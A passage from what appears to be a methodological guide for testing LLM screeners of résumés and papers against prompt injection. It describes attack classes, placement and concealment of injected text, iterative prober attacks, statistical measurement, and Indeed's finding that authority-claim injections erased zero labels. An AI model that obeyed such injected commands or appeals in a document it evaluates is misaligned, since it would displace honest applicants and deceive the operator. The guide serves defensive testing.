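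*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) shows most clearly what a prober could achieve. One LLM rewrites a paper's abstract in eight ways, and a second LLM reviews and scores the paper with each version. The first LLM then sees its versions with their scores and writes eight more. Kaneko ran 32 such rounds and averaged eight scores for each version, which comes to 2,048 scores per paper, not counting the first batch. Automatic checks removed any version that strayed too far from the original meaning or read unnaturally. The average score rose from 2.7 for the original papers to between 4.2 and 4.5 when the same model gave all the scores. When a different model gave the final score, the papers still averaged between 3.2 and 3.8.

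An applicant who tunes a submission on a different model from the employer's may keep part of the benefit. Nobody could reapply for a job 2,000 times, but anyone can buy that many queries to a commercial model and hope the employer uses a similar one. Kaneko's rewritten abstracts contain no commands and hide nothing, and human judges found that they preserved the original meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases. They therefore count as honest self-promotion, even when they raise the score.

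A service could do the same work once and sell it many times, though the evidence from real résumés so far suggests that applicants use free templates, not machine-optimised text. If the screener compares applicants with each other, the service's clients would also compete with one another. Baxi and colleagues put the same promotional text into more and more résumés in a pool of ten equally qualified candidates. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage shrank with each added user and nearly vanished once about eight in ten had it. If a screener scores each résumé separately, one client's manipulation does not weaken another's, and all of them can pass the cut-off. Operators should therefore include some test pools with several attackers if their screener ranks applicants, but can skip this if it scores them separately.

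Most operators should start with the copier, because applicants like this certainly exist. Testing with the paraphraser and the prober shows how much safety margin the screener has if applicants get better at manipulating it. The service matters most to an operator with many thousands of applicants, or one whose screener many other employers also use, because a tuned submission can then work more than once.

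### What the manipulation acts on

The simplest attack on a model's instructions is a bare request for a good result. Others order the model to drop its task, or imitate the output of a completed assessment so that the candidate appears to have already passed. Real attacks usually combine several of these, so testers need at least one plain request and one combination.

Attacks that add false evidence of an applicant's qualifications can use either a list of keywords or an invented account of experience. Mu and colleagues tested these separately, using hidden keywords taken from the job advertisement in one attack and an invented past job, with a title, dates and achievements to match, in the other. It is worth keeping them separate because screeners use evidence differently. Software that extracts skills and matches them to a list may count a bare keyword, whereas a model that assesses described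 experience may ignore the keyword but accept the invented job. Some real résumés also contain hidden degrees and certificates. In a grant proposal, the equivalent would be a concealed paragraph of preliminary results.

To attack the criteria, the testers write a false statement about the standard, such as the note waiving the SQL requirement. Unlike Mu and colleagues, they should leave out any request for a verdict, so that the test measures only the effect of the false statement.

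Appeals to sympathy or authority are meant to make the model favour a candidate for reasons unrelated to the job. Akdemir and Levy drafted ten test texts with Google's Gemini 2.5 and edited them by hand. Five appeal to sympathy, using a charity that depends on the candidate, a serious illness, plain guilt, past discrimination and single parenthood. Others claim authority, for example by stating that the chief executive has already chosen the candidate, and one threatens the model with termination. The authority claims were more effective overall than the appeals to sympathy.

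All five sympathy texts also ask for top ratings, so a higher score could come from either the appeal or the command. To separate the two effects, an operator needs one version with the hardship alone and another with the request added. The operator also has to decide which appeals are legitimate. A university may want applicants to write about illness or poverty in an admissions essay, and may intend such essays to score higher. Akdemir and Levy do not consider a visible request for fair treatment improper.

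### Position, concealment, format, language and repetition

Whether an injected sentence works can depend on where it is placed. Mu and colleagues inserted each attack at the start and end of the candidate's summary, in fields such as the name or job title, and at the end of the résumé. The most vulnerable position depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about twice as vulnerable at the start of the summary as at the end of the résumé, while GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable at the end. The advice applicants copy usually tells them to put the text at the bottom of the page, so testers should always include that position, but they can't assume it is the worst one for their screener.

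Each attack should also have a visible and a concealed version. If the concealed version fails and the visible one works, the parser has probably protected the model by dropping the text, which a replacement parser may not do. If both fail, the model itself resisted the attack. Barach's benchmark covers a reasonable range, with eight kinds of concealment and one visible note. Li and colleagues used a different kind, in which the page shows harmless words while the parser extracts other words from the same spot. A check only for invisible text would miss this because no text on the page is invisible.

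Each file format may pass through different software, so testers should use every format that the operator accepts, including text that applicants paste into a web form. Barach's benchmark includes no PDF or Word files, so its results do not apply to an employer that receives almost only those formats.

Researchers have studied the language of attacks much less. Akdemir and Levy tested only English and warn that models could be far more vulnerable in other languages. An operator that accepts applications in French and Arabic should write attacks in both and also try a French command inside an English résumé.

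Findings conflict on whether repeating a text helps. Akdemir and Levy saw three copies work better than one, but they did not study this closely. Li and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and nine copies on Gemini-3-Flash and found no steady improvement. The number of copies is therefore a good candidate to hold fixed, with a few extra runs to check that changing it makes no large difference.

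### Start from real attempts, then revise them

Real attempts show what applicants actually send, and testers should begin with them. But a test that stops there can reassure the operator wrongly.

Collu and colleagues took a command that authors had hidden in real preprints and added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for a review five times with the command and five times without it. One paper's average rating went from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, the other's stayed at 8, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe. The researchers redesigned the prompts and tried them on 26 rejected papers, where they generally worked. In later comparisons, other people's prompts either had no effect or did worse than the new ones.

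The starting ratings were also a problem, since a paper that already scores 8 has little room to rise. Li and colleagues used almost the same command but counted only papers that had scored below 8 without it. The command raised the scores of about two-thirds of these papers with GPT-4o-mini, but fewer than a tenth with GPT-5.4. An attack may fail because the wording was weak, the model was strong or the submission was badly chosen, so testers need to rule out weak wording and a badly chosen submission before concluding that the model resisted the attack.

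To revise an attack by hand, the tester reads the screener's answer, works out why the attack failed, and changes one thing. If the explanation doesn't mention a hidden skill, the next version might describe a project that used it. If the model comments on a suspicious instruction, the next version might replace the instruction with a statement of fact. Logging each version and its result makes the attack repeatable. A limit on revisions, set at zero for a copier, keeps the tester's effort in line with that of the attacker in the threat model.

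Another LLM can do the rewriting, as in Kaneko's method, which saves labour but makes it easier for testers to overestimate how well an attack works. Scores vary from run to run, so the best of several hundred versions probably owes part of its score to luck. Kaneko limited this problem by averaging eight scores per version. As a control, Kaneko generated the same number of paraphrases without showing the attacking model any scores, and these raised the results only slightly. Testers should take similar precautions and score the winning version again in fresh runs before reporting how well it works.

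Testers should also keep the submissions they use to revise their attacks separate from those they use for the final test. Kaneko set aside 64 papers per conference for development and used another 128 for evaluation. Without this separation, testers may produce an attack that fits a dozen particular résumés, and the operator would learn little about how the system handles others.

### Choosing the base submissions

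A base submission is an honest document that testers copy to make a clean version and attacked versions. The base submissions need to include clearly weak, borderline and strong cases.

Clearly weak submissions show whether manipulation can get someone through who should not pass. They are most useful when weak for a known reason, like the backend engineering résumé that lacks only SQL, because the testers can then aim an attack at that gap and see whether the screener's explanation changes. Borderline submissions make small effects visible, since a few points can move them over the cut-off. Strong submissions would pass anyway, but they show whether manipulation backfires, and the operator will need them later to check that a fix does not harm good applicants.

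Human opinion is not enough to sort submissions into these groups. ICLR had rejected the two papers that GPT-4o scored 8 or higher. Models also disagree. Mu and colleagues found that one model judged 80% of 463 job-candidate pairs to be matches, while another judged only 20% of the same pairs to be matches. A résumé that is borderline for one screener can therefore fall far below the cut-off for another. The testers should run a larger set of clean submissions through their own screener several times, then choose those that score well below, near and well above its cut-off.

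Operators should also check that enough submissions remain in each group. When Li and colleagues kept only papers whose scores could still rise, Llama-3.3-70B had rated nearly everything so highly that only about eight of the 300 papers from one conference were left, too few for a meaningful success rate.

Human agreement is also useful for the clearly weak group. Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 pairs of jobs and candidates. All three agreed on only 25 pairs, and they judged 19 of those unsuitable. If the screener promotes one of those 19 after an attack, it is hard to argue that the candidate was suitable anyway.

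Synthetic submissions are the simplest source. They involve no real person's data, and testers can vary one quality at a time. Baxi and colleagues, for example, gave résumés from a single template either five or ten years of experience. But synthetic documents tend to be short and tidy. Those in Barach's benchmark average 462 characters, so an added sentence makes up a much larger share of the text than it would in a real résumé. Tidy documents also do little to test the parser.

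Real documents correct for this but bring obligations, since résumés are, as Barach points out, personal data under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A sensible mixture is mostly synthetic submissions, matched to real ones in length and layout, with a smaller number of real résumés from volunteers, such as staff members, who have agreed to this use. Testers should first check the real résumés for hidden text, which a volunteer's template may contain.

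The set should also cover the range of jobs the screener will handle. Baxi and colleagues tested only one job, in IT support, and caution that effect sizes may differ for other roles. Mu and colleagues drew on 14 professional fields. An operator that hires nurses, accountants and drivers needs to include all three in its test, even if that leaves fewer submissions for each.

### Keeping the number of tests manageable

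Suppose an operator chooses 60 base submissions: 20 clearly weak, 30 borderline and 10 strong. It wants to test five classes of attack (commands, hidden skills, invented experience, false criteria and appeals), in four positions and two file formats. That makes

60 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 attacked copies,

or 7,200 runs if the testers run each copy three times. The clean copies need the same treatment in both formats, which adds 60 × 2 × 3 = 360 runs and brings the total to 7,560.

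At the earlier price of 1.3 cents per résumé, the computing would cost only about $100. But someone has to build and check 2,400 files, and a vendor may not let a customer submit thousands of invented applicants.

Published studies have reduced the number of tests they run in several ways. Li and colleagues tested 12 models with one attack in one position, and varied position, repetition and wording on a single model. Baxi and colleagues chose the top or bottom of the résumé at random in each round. They also cut the number of rounds from 100 to 30 when several candidates attacked at once, because there are 252 ways to choose five attackers from a pool of ten.

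The operator could reduce its own test as follows:

| Stage | What the testers run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parser check | 5 submissions × 4 positions × 2 formats, through the parser only | 0 |
| Pilot | 12 submissions × 5 classes × 4 positions, one format, once each | 240 |
| Revision | The same 12 submissions × 5 classes × 4 rewrites, in the best position | 240 |
| Main test | The other 48 submissions × 5 classes, best version and position, three times each | 720 |
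| Clean copies | 60 submissions, three times each | 180 |
| Second format | 12 submissions from the main test, 1 clean and 5 attacked copies of each, once each | 72 |
| Total | | 1,452 |

This is less than a fifth of the full number, and unlike the full grid it includes time for revising the attacks. Most of the reduction comes from testing the parser separately. Whether text survives extraction depends on the format, the position and the method of concealment, and hardly at all on what the text means. Forty files can test this without any requests to the model. If both formats produce the same extracted text, the model will receive the same input, so a small check of the second format is enough. Otherwise, the second format needs its own main test.

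The reduced plan chooses the best position from twelve single runs, which is weak evidence, so if two positions perform similarly, the testers should carry both into the main test. The plan might also miss an unusual combination, such as an appeal that works only in the middle of a document. An operator more interested in the average applicant than the worst case could instead assign each attacked copy a random position, as Baxi and colleagues did.

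The test should keep the borderline submissions, because small effects can change the decisions on them. It should also keep the repeated runs of the clean copies, because without them nobody can tell an effect from ordinary variation.

### Who should run the test, and with what access

The people who built the screener know its parser and prompt best, but they are poorly suited to attack it alone. Barach lists the fact that one person wrote both the attacks and the detector as a weakness of the benchmark. The second set of attacks was meant to reduce this problem, but the author still chose which blind spots to target. A better team has an engineer who can inspect the extracted text, a recruiter or subject expert who can tell a weak submission from a strong one, and an attack writer who had no part in writing the prompt or the filters. In a small organisation one person may have to fill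 two of these roles, but someone other than the screener's author should still write the attacks.

An operator that built its own screener can give this team the extracted text, the full prompt, the raw answer and a copy of the system that handles no real applications. Akdemir and Levy tested Indeed's system offline with this kind of access, and they urge other developers to do the same. The team should attack the same model and settings that the operator will use.

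An organisation that buys its screener from a vendor can often test it only by uploading files as an applicant would and reading the results as a recruiter would. It should get the vendor's written permission first. Otherwise the vendor may mistake the test for a real attack, and invented candidates may end up in databases that other people rely on. The organisation should create a test vacancy that real applicants can't see, so that the test doesn't affect anyone's ranking, and delete the invented candidates afterwards.

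Even with this limited access, the buyer can answer the main question, which is whether the attacked copy gets a better result than the clean one. Ten borderline submissions, with one clean and five attacked copies of each, make 120 applications if the buyer submits everything twice. Two people could upload that many in a few days. The software may merge applications that share a name and email address, so each copy will probably need its own invented identity. The names should suggest the same sex and ethnicity as far as possible, in case either affects the model's output.

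The buyer can also learn something about the parser without seeing it. The testers put a harmless invented detail, such as a certificate that does not exist, in concealed text and nowhere else. If the certificate appears in the screener's explanation or list of skills, the parser has passed hidden text to the model. If it does not appear, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have received the detail and ignored it.

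Whenever an attack fails through this route, the buyer cannot tell whether the parser removed the text, a filter caught it or the model resisted it, and so cannot tell which change to the product would undo the protection. The vendor may also update the model during the test without notice. The buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the text extracted from the test files, the model version, and a promise to change nothing until the test is over. A vendor that won't share its prompt may still agree to these requests.

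## Measuring whether manipulation changed the decision

An attacked copy may pass for reasons unrelated to the attack. LLMs often answer the same request differently, so an unchanged résumé near the cut-off can fail on one run and pass on another. Testers therefore compare each attacked copy with the clean copy of the same résumé, and measure how much the clean copy's result varies across repeated runs.

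### The paired test step by step

For each base submission, the testers:

1. run the clean copy and record its label, score or rank, and whether it passed;
2. run the same clean copy again as a new request, to find the noise floor, which is how often the outcome improves with no change to the submission;
3. run the attacked copy with the same model, prompt, criteria and cut-off;
4. compare the attacked result with the second clean result.

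The testers compare the attacked copies with the second clean run because they used the first to choose the submissions. Some submissions scored just below the cut-off in the first run by chance and would score higher in another run even without an attack. If the testers used the first run as the baseline, they would wrongly attribute that increase to the attack.

Pairing removes the differences between applicants, since a strong résumé is strong in both versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated this benefit for a comparison of two models on 164 programming problems. If researchers ignore that both models answered the same problems, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the answers problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces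 it to between 2 and 4.

The clean and attacked copies should differ only in the manipulation. A vendor may update its model during the test, so it is safer to run the two copies close together, in random order. In a ranking, both should be ranked against the same competitors in the same order. A buyer who has to give each copy a different invented identity should also swap the names between the two copies for half of the submissions. Roy and colleagues found no consistent difference between groups of surnames, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under one surname and 78 under another. That gap may be noise rather than an effect of the name, but either way it could hide the effect of an attack.

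Adding text also changes a document's length and layout, and the screener may react to those changes instead of to the words. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote 102 invented candidate profiles in four ways that kept the facts the same, such as turning bullet points into paragraphs. Six small open models then scored the profiles. Depending on the model, the rewriting changed which of two candidates came out ahead, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. These rates are high, even though some of the changes did no harm because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified.

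Testers can control for this with a third copy that contains a harmless sentence of the same length, in the same position and hidden in the same way. If the harmless sentence raises scores as much as a command does, the screener is reacting to the formatting, not the instruction.

### How large the noise floor can be

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and engineers often set it to zero to try to remove variation between runs. This reduces the variation but does not reliably eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict between runs from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

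In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare chatbot answers ten times each, at temperature zero and with fixed model versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while the rate for the least stable model reached 9.7%. The changes were concentrated in close cases. In cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, it changed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that rounding differences and the way cloud providers group and route requests caused the changes, but did not test these explanations.

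Newer models are not always more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistent the results of 14 models were across runs. On one of its two benchmarks, the small Qwen 3 8B model ranked first and GPT-5.4 ranked second to last.

These models were judging chatbot answers, so the percentages will not carry over to a screener. The operator has to measure its own screener's noise floor on the same kinds of submission that it attacks. A clearly weak résumé may fail every time while a borderline one passes in a third of its runs, so an average over the whole pool would understate the noise among borderline cases.

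Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being studied. A screener that would pass a certain résumé 60% of the time might pass it every time at temperature zero. The operator should test at the temperature it will use in practice and run each copy several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five.

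More runs help only up to a point. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from differences between the questions, so only adding questions can reduce it.

A control without any attack is also useful when an honest submission might achieve the attacker's goal. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, includes such a control. With no injected text, one model's paper reviews still met the attacker's goal about 3% of the time.

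### What counts as a better outcome

The testers must also define success. Five measures are useful for screeners, where δ is a chosen margin and *t* is the cut-off:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Improvement in label | attacked label > clean label, with labels numbered from worst to best |
| Score rise beyond a margin | attacked score > clean score + δ |
| Crossing the cut-off | clean score < *t* ≤ attacked score |
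| Rank gain | clean rank − attacked rank |
| Share of honest applicants displaced | honest applicants who lose their place ÷ honest applicants on the clean shortlist |

When success is defined by a label, a score rise or a threshold crossing, the attack success rate is the share of attacked submissions that meet the definition. Barach, for example, counts a rise of more than 10 points on a 100-point scale as one sign of success.

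Suppose a screener labels candidates "reject" below 65 points, "possible" from 65 to 79 and "strong" from 80, and passes everyone with at least 65. Three invented applicants get these results:

| Applicant | Clean score | Attacked score | Better label? | Rise of more than 10? | Crosses the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 66 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | 30 | 55 | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | 72 | 84 | Yes | Yes | No |

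Ana's score rises the least, but she is the only one who gets through because of the attack. An operator that counted only large score rises would record successes for Ben and Carla and miss Ana. Ben's 25 extra points don't change the decision at the present cut-off, but they would if the operator lowered it to 50. Score changes are therefore worth recording even when the decision stays the same.

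Changes in rank can mislead in a similar way. If 20 people get interviews, manipulation that moves a candidate from 150th place to 60th doesn't change the decision, but manipulation that moves a candidate from 21st to 20th does.

The average rank gain and the share of candidates who rise can also give different answers about which group benefited more. Baxi and colleagues added a sentence of praise to one résumé in a pool of more and less experienced candidates, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 rank the pool. Less experienced candidates rose by 3.0 places on average, but only 41% of them rose at all. More experienced candidates rose by only 1.5 places on average, presumably because they started near the top and had little room to rise, but 59% of them rose.

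The share of candidates who rise also needs a noise floor. If a screener ranked ten equal candidates at random, each would have a 10% chance of getting the same rank on a rerun, a 45% chance of a better one and a 45% chance of a worse one. A manipulation with no effect would therefore show a "success rate" of 45%, although the average rank gain would be zero because the rises and falls would cancel out.

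To measure displacement, the testers run the whole pool once without attacks and once with attacks in some submissions. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and 20 places, five manipulators got onto the shortlist. If all 20 people on the clean shortlist were honest, the attack displaced 25% of them. The five displaced people are only 0.5% of the 990 honest applicants, so dividing by 990 would make the same attack look trivial. The testers should also rerun the pool without attacks, since chance may replace a few people on the shortlist.

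For most operators, the main measure should be whether the attacked copy passes when the clean copy does not, because the applicant wants to pass. Operators should choose this measure before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who wants the screener to look safe will probably find that one of the five measures supports that conclusion.

None of these measures will work for answers the software cannot read. Baxi and colleagues discarded incomplete rankings, which is reasonable in a study of rank. An operator should count unreadable answers separately for clean and attacked copies, since some attackers want the screener to fail.

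### An example with 200 submissions

Suppose an operator attacks 200 submissions that scored just below the cut-off in the first clean run. On the clean rerun 8 of them pass, and when attacked 30 pass:

| | Attacked copy passes | Attacked copy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun passes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Clean rerun fails | 26 | 166 | 192 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The noise floor is 8 out of 200, or 4%, and 15% of the attacked copies pass. The net effect is the difference,

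(30 − 8) / 200 = (26 − 4) / 200 = 11 percentage points.

Comparing each attacked copy with its clean rerun gives an attack success rate of 13%, from the 26 submissions that passed only when attacked. An operator that skipped the clean rerun would have reported 15%. The 13% still includes some submissions that passed by chance. Between two runs with no attack, about as many submissions change from fail to pass by chance as from pass to fail, so the four that passed only when clean give a rough estimate of how many of the 26 passed by chance.

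*AdvSim2Real* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that use websites, applies the same reasoning to 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs. In 29.1% of pairs the agent succeeded only in the clean run, and in 5.5% it succeeded only in the attacked run. The study treats the 5.5% as a measure of ordinary variation.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the difference. Let *b* be the number that pass only when attacked (26) and *c* the number that pass only when clean (4). With a small correction for low counts, the formula, as given in *LLMAdBench* (2026), is

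χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 21² / 30 = 14.7.

If the attack had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so 14.7 is strong evidence of an effect.

The test leaves out the 170 submissions that got the same result in both runs and uses only the 30 whose result changed. If the attack had no effect, each of these 30 would be equally likely to have passed in either run, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 tosses splitting at least as unevenly as the observed 26 to 4 is about 1 in 17,000.

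The exact version of the test calculates this coin-toss probability directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when fewer than 25 results changed, and the corrected formula otherwise. The choice can matter in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap between two models that is significant at the usual 5% level under an approximate formula (*p* = 0.049) but not under the exact test (*p* = 0.054). Testers should pick a version in advance, and with today's software they have little reason not to use the exact one.

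McNemar's test does not measure how large the effect is. For that, the operator needs the standard error of the difference:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(30 − 22² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.6 points.

Going about two standard errors either side of 11 gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6 to 16 points.

This result applies only to submissions just below the cut-off. If a tenth of applicants fall in that band and the attack does nothing for the others, the average benefit across all applicants is 1.1 points. The smaller figure helps estimate how many decisions would change if every applicant used the attack, while the larger one measures the benefit to a borderline applicant.

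The operator can check the whole procedure by applying it to two clean runs, where the true effect is zero. If it repeatedly finds an effect between clean runs, the procedure is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose another attack gets none of 200 clearly weak submissions past the cut-off. Its true success rate could still be above zero. The calculation used earlier for 100 résumés without hidden text shows how high the rate *p* could plausibly be:

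*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of submissions approximates this upper bound, unless the number is very small. No successes in 48 submissions gives an upper bound of about 6%, and none in 20 gives about 14%, which is poor reassurance for a system that will judge thousands of people.

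This bound applies only to the attack tested, on submissions like those in the test, with the screener's current settings. It assumes that the 200 submissions are a random sample from a larger population, as Miller assumes of test questions. An operator can approximate this by drawing the submissions at random from past applications.

Attacks are different because testers pick them by hand from those they have found or thought of, and a real attacker can choose others. If five attacks fail, that puts no statistical limit on how well a sixth might work. For example, a confidence interval for the command that Collu and colleagues copied from real preprints would not have shown how much better their redesigned prompts worked.

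An operator with a collection of real manipulated submissions could draw attacks from it at random and estimate how often attempts like those succeed. The estimate would hold only until applicants changed their methods. Running the same five attacks on 2,000 submissions instead of 200 would make the estimated success rates for those five more precise, but it would not show how often untested attacks succeed.

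### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker may get several chances, by reapplying or by sending applications to several vacancies that use the same screener. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is at the 1.5% upper bound, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%, chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes in 200 attempts is therefore compatible with a persistent attacker having a chance that high.

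Applicants who reapply many times can also pass by luck alone. In the 200-submission example, an honest applicant with the average 4% chance on each rerun would have a 56% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. Limiting reapplications would reduce both this problem and the risk from manipulation.

Real tries may not be independent, however. A screener that gives nearly the same answer every time will keep rejecting the same file. Success rates also vary between submissions, and the same average of 1.5% can have very different consequences:

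| How the 1.5% average arises | Average chance of success within 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every submission has a 1.5% chance per try | 26% |
| A tenth of submissions have a 15% chance, the rest none | 9.6% |
| 1.5% of submissions always succeed, the rest never | 1.5% |

Studies of jailbreaking have found this slower growth when they average over many harmful requests. For a single request with independent tries, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. But the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind, so the average rises more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that the average success rate after *k* tries, ASR(*k*), follows a power law,

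−log ASR(*k*) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*c*),

where *a* and *c* are positive constants fitted to the data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but accepts that averaging over unequal success rates produces curves of roughly this kind.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method from Feng and colleagues, who use the spread of success rates to predict the result of many tries from fewer, such as 1,000 from 100. To do this, an operator would need to run each attacked submission repeatedly, since one run of each cannot distinguish the cases in the table. If none of the runs succeeded, the operator would have little to base a prediction on.

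Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because a prober improves the attack between tries, which may make later tries more likely to succeed than the first. But the gains can shrink quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one method that revises its jailbreaks step by step achieved about half of its successes against Fable 5 at the first step.

The simplest approach is to test as many tries and revisions as the threat model allows. If applicants can apply three times, testers can give each attacked submission three tries, count it as a success if any try passes, and give the clean copy three tries as well.

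### Testing many attacks at once

A test of five attack classes in four positions makes 20 comparisons. If none of the attacks worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method, which *LLMAdBench* uses for families of paired tests, corrects for this. The testers sort the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the attack did nothing) from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its limit. The attack in the 200-submission example has a *p*-value of about 0.00006, well below even the strictest limit, so it would still count as significant.

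A strict correction reduces false alarms but makes real weaknesses easier to miss, which is the worse error in a security test. An attack that looks significant only before the correction is still worth running again on fresh submissions. The rerun costs a few dollars of computing, and applicants may lose interviews if a real weakness is ignored.

### Repeated runs of the same submission

Ten runs of each of 20 submissions produce 200 results, but not 200 independent ones. A résumé that resisted the attack nine times will probably resist it a tenth time. With *m* runs per submission and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same submission, the results carry about as much information as

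total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent results. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 36. An operator that saw no successes in them and claimed the 1.5% upper bound would be far too confident.

Mistakes of this kind can be large. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

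The easiest remedy is to treat the submission as the unit. The testers average the clean runs of each submission, average its attacked runs, and subtract to get one difference, *d*, per submission. With *n* submissions and an average difference of *d̄*, the standard error is

√(Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1)) / √*n*.

This works for scores as well as pass rates. McNemar's test needs a single pair of results from each submission, so it does not suit averages. When five attacks on a résumé are compared with the same clean copy, an unusually low clean score would make all five look effective. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes statistical models that handle several conditions on the same items, and *evalci* (2026) is a free software library for paired and grouped results.

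### How many submissions are enough

The number of submissions depends on the smallest effect the operator wants to detect and on the noise. Kotawala gives the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results. With *B* as the share of submissions expected to pass only when attacked and *C* as the share expected to pass only when clean, the test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*B* + *C* − (*B* − *C*)²) / (*B* − *C*)²

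submissions. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If *C* stays at 2%, as in the 200-submission example, the requirements are:

| Net effect to detect | Submissions needed |
|---|---|
| 11 points | about 90 |
| 5 points | about 275 |
| 2 points | about 1,170 |

Many sample-size calculators assume two separate groups. Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting their output to pairs gives only half the number needed, such as 515 instead of 1,028.

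By this formula, the main test in the earlier plan, with 48 submissions per attack class, would reliably detect only effects of about 17 points or more if it ran each copy once. The planned three runs per copy improve on this somewhat, but many of the 48 submissions are too weak or too strong for a modest attack to change the decision. An operator worried about smaller effects should add borderline submissions before adding runs. If it cannot get enough, it can compare average scores instead of passes, since a consistent three-point rise in scores may be clear in the average even when it moves only one or two submissions over the cut-off.

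## What published tests of screening systems found

### Indeed's test of its own labeller

The job site Indeed attacked an LLM component while deciding whether to adopt it. The component labels how well a résumé meets each of an employer's criteria, and other parts of the site use the labels to summarise and explain matches. Indeed had previously produced these labels with hand-written rules and older machine-learning models. Akdemir and Levy wanted to know whether an LLM could replace those methods without applicants being able to manipulate it.

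The labeller gives each criterion a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means that nothing in the résumé shows or implies that the applicant meets it. Akdemir and Levy took 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria between them, and tested every combination of

10 injected texts × 5 models × 12 prompt arrangements × 2 output formats = 1,200 experiments.

In each experiment, the researchers first ran the labeller on the 50 clean résumés. They then inserted three copies of one text between the work experience and education sections and ran the labeller again. They counted the attack as successful if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount.

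The 52% success rate in this study is therefore the share of experiments in which the attack detectably shifted the labels, not the share of applicants who got a better result.

| Model | Released | Success rate overall | With its best prompt | With its worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | April 2025 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
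| gpt-4.1-nano | April 2025 | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

Successful attacks were often completely effective. With gpt-4.1-mini and an unprotected prompt, a text claiming that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate reduced the number of zero scores from 131 to none. The model credited all 50 applicants with some evidence for every criterion.

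That text was also the most effective overall, with a success rate of 46.7%. A plain order to disregard earlier instructions, which is closest to what applicants paste into their résumés, succeeded in only 16.7% of experiments. An appeal on behalf of a single parent succeeded more often, at 30.8%. An operator that tested only the plain order would have badly underestimated the risk.

### How much the prompt helped

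The prompt arrangements differed in where they put the résumé, whether they enclosed it in tags marking it as untrusted, and whether they warned the model about manipulation. With neither tags nor a warning, the success rate across the five models reached 54%. The best arrangement put the résumé in the user's message, enclosed it in tags, and placed warnings immediately before and after it. This cut the success rate to 4% (two of 50 experiments, both with gpt-4.1-nano).

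The position of the warning mattered a good deal. Attacks succeeded in 16% to 20% of experiments with the same tags and a similar warning in the system message, where developers put their general instructions. Tags without a warning achieved little, reducing the success rate from 54% to 48% when the résumé arrived as the result of a tool call.

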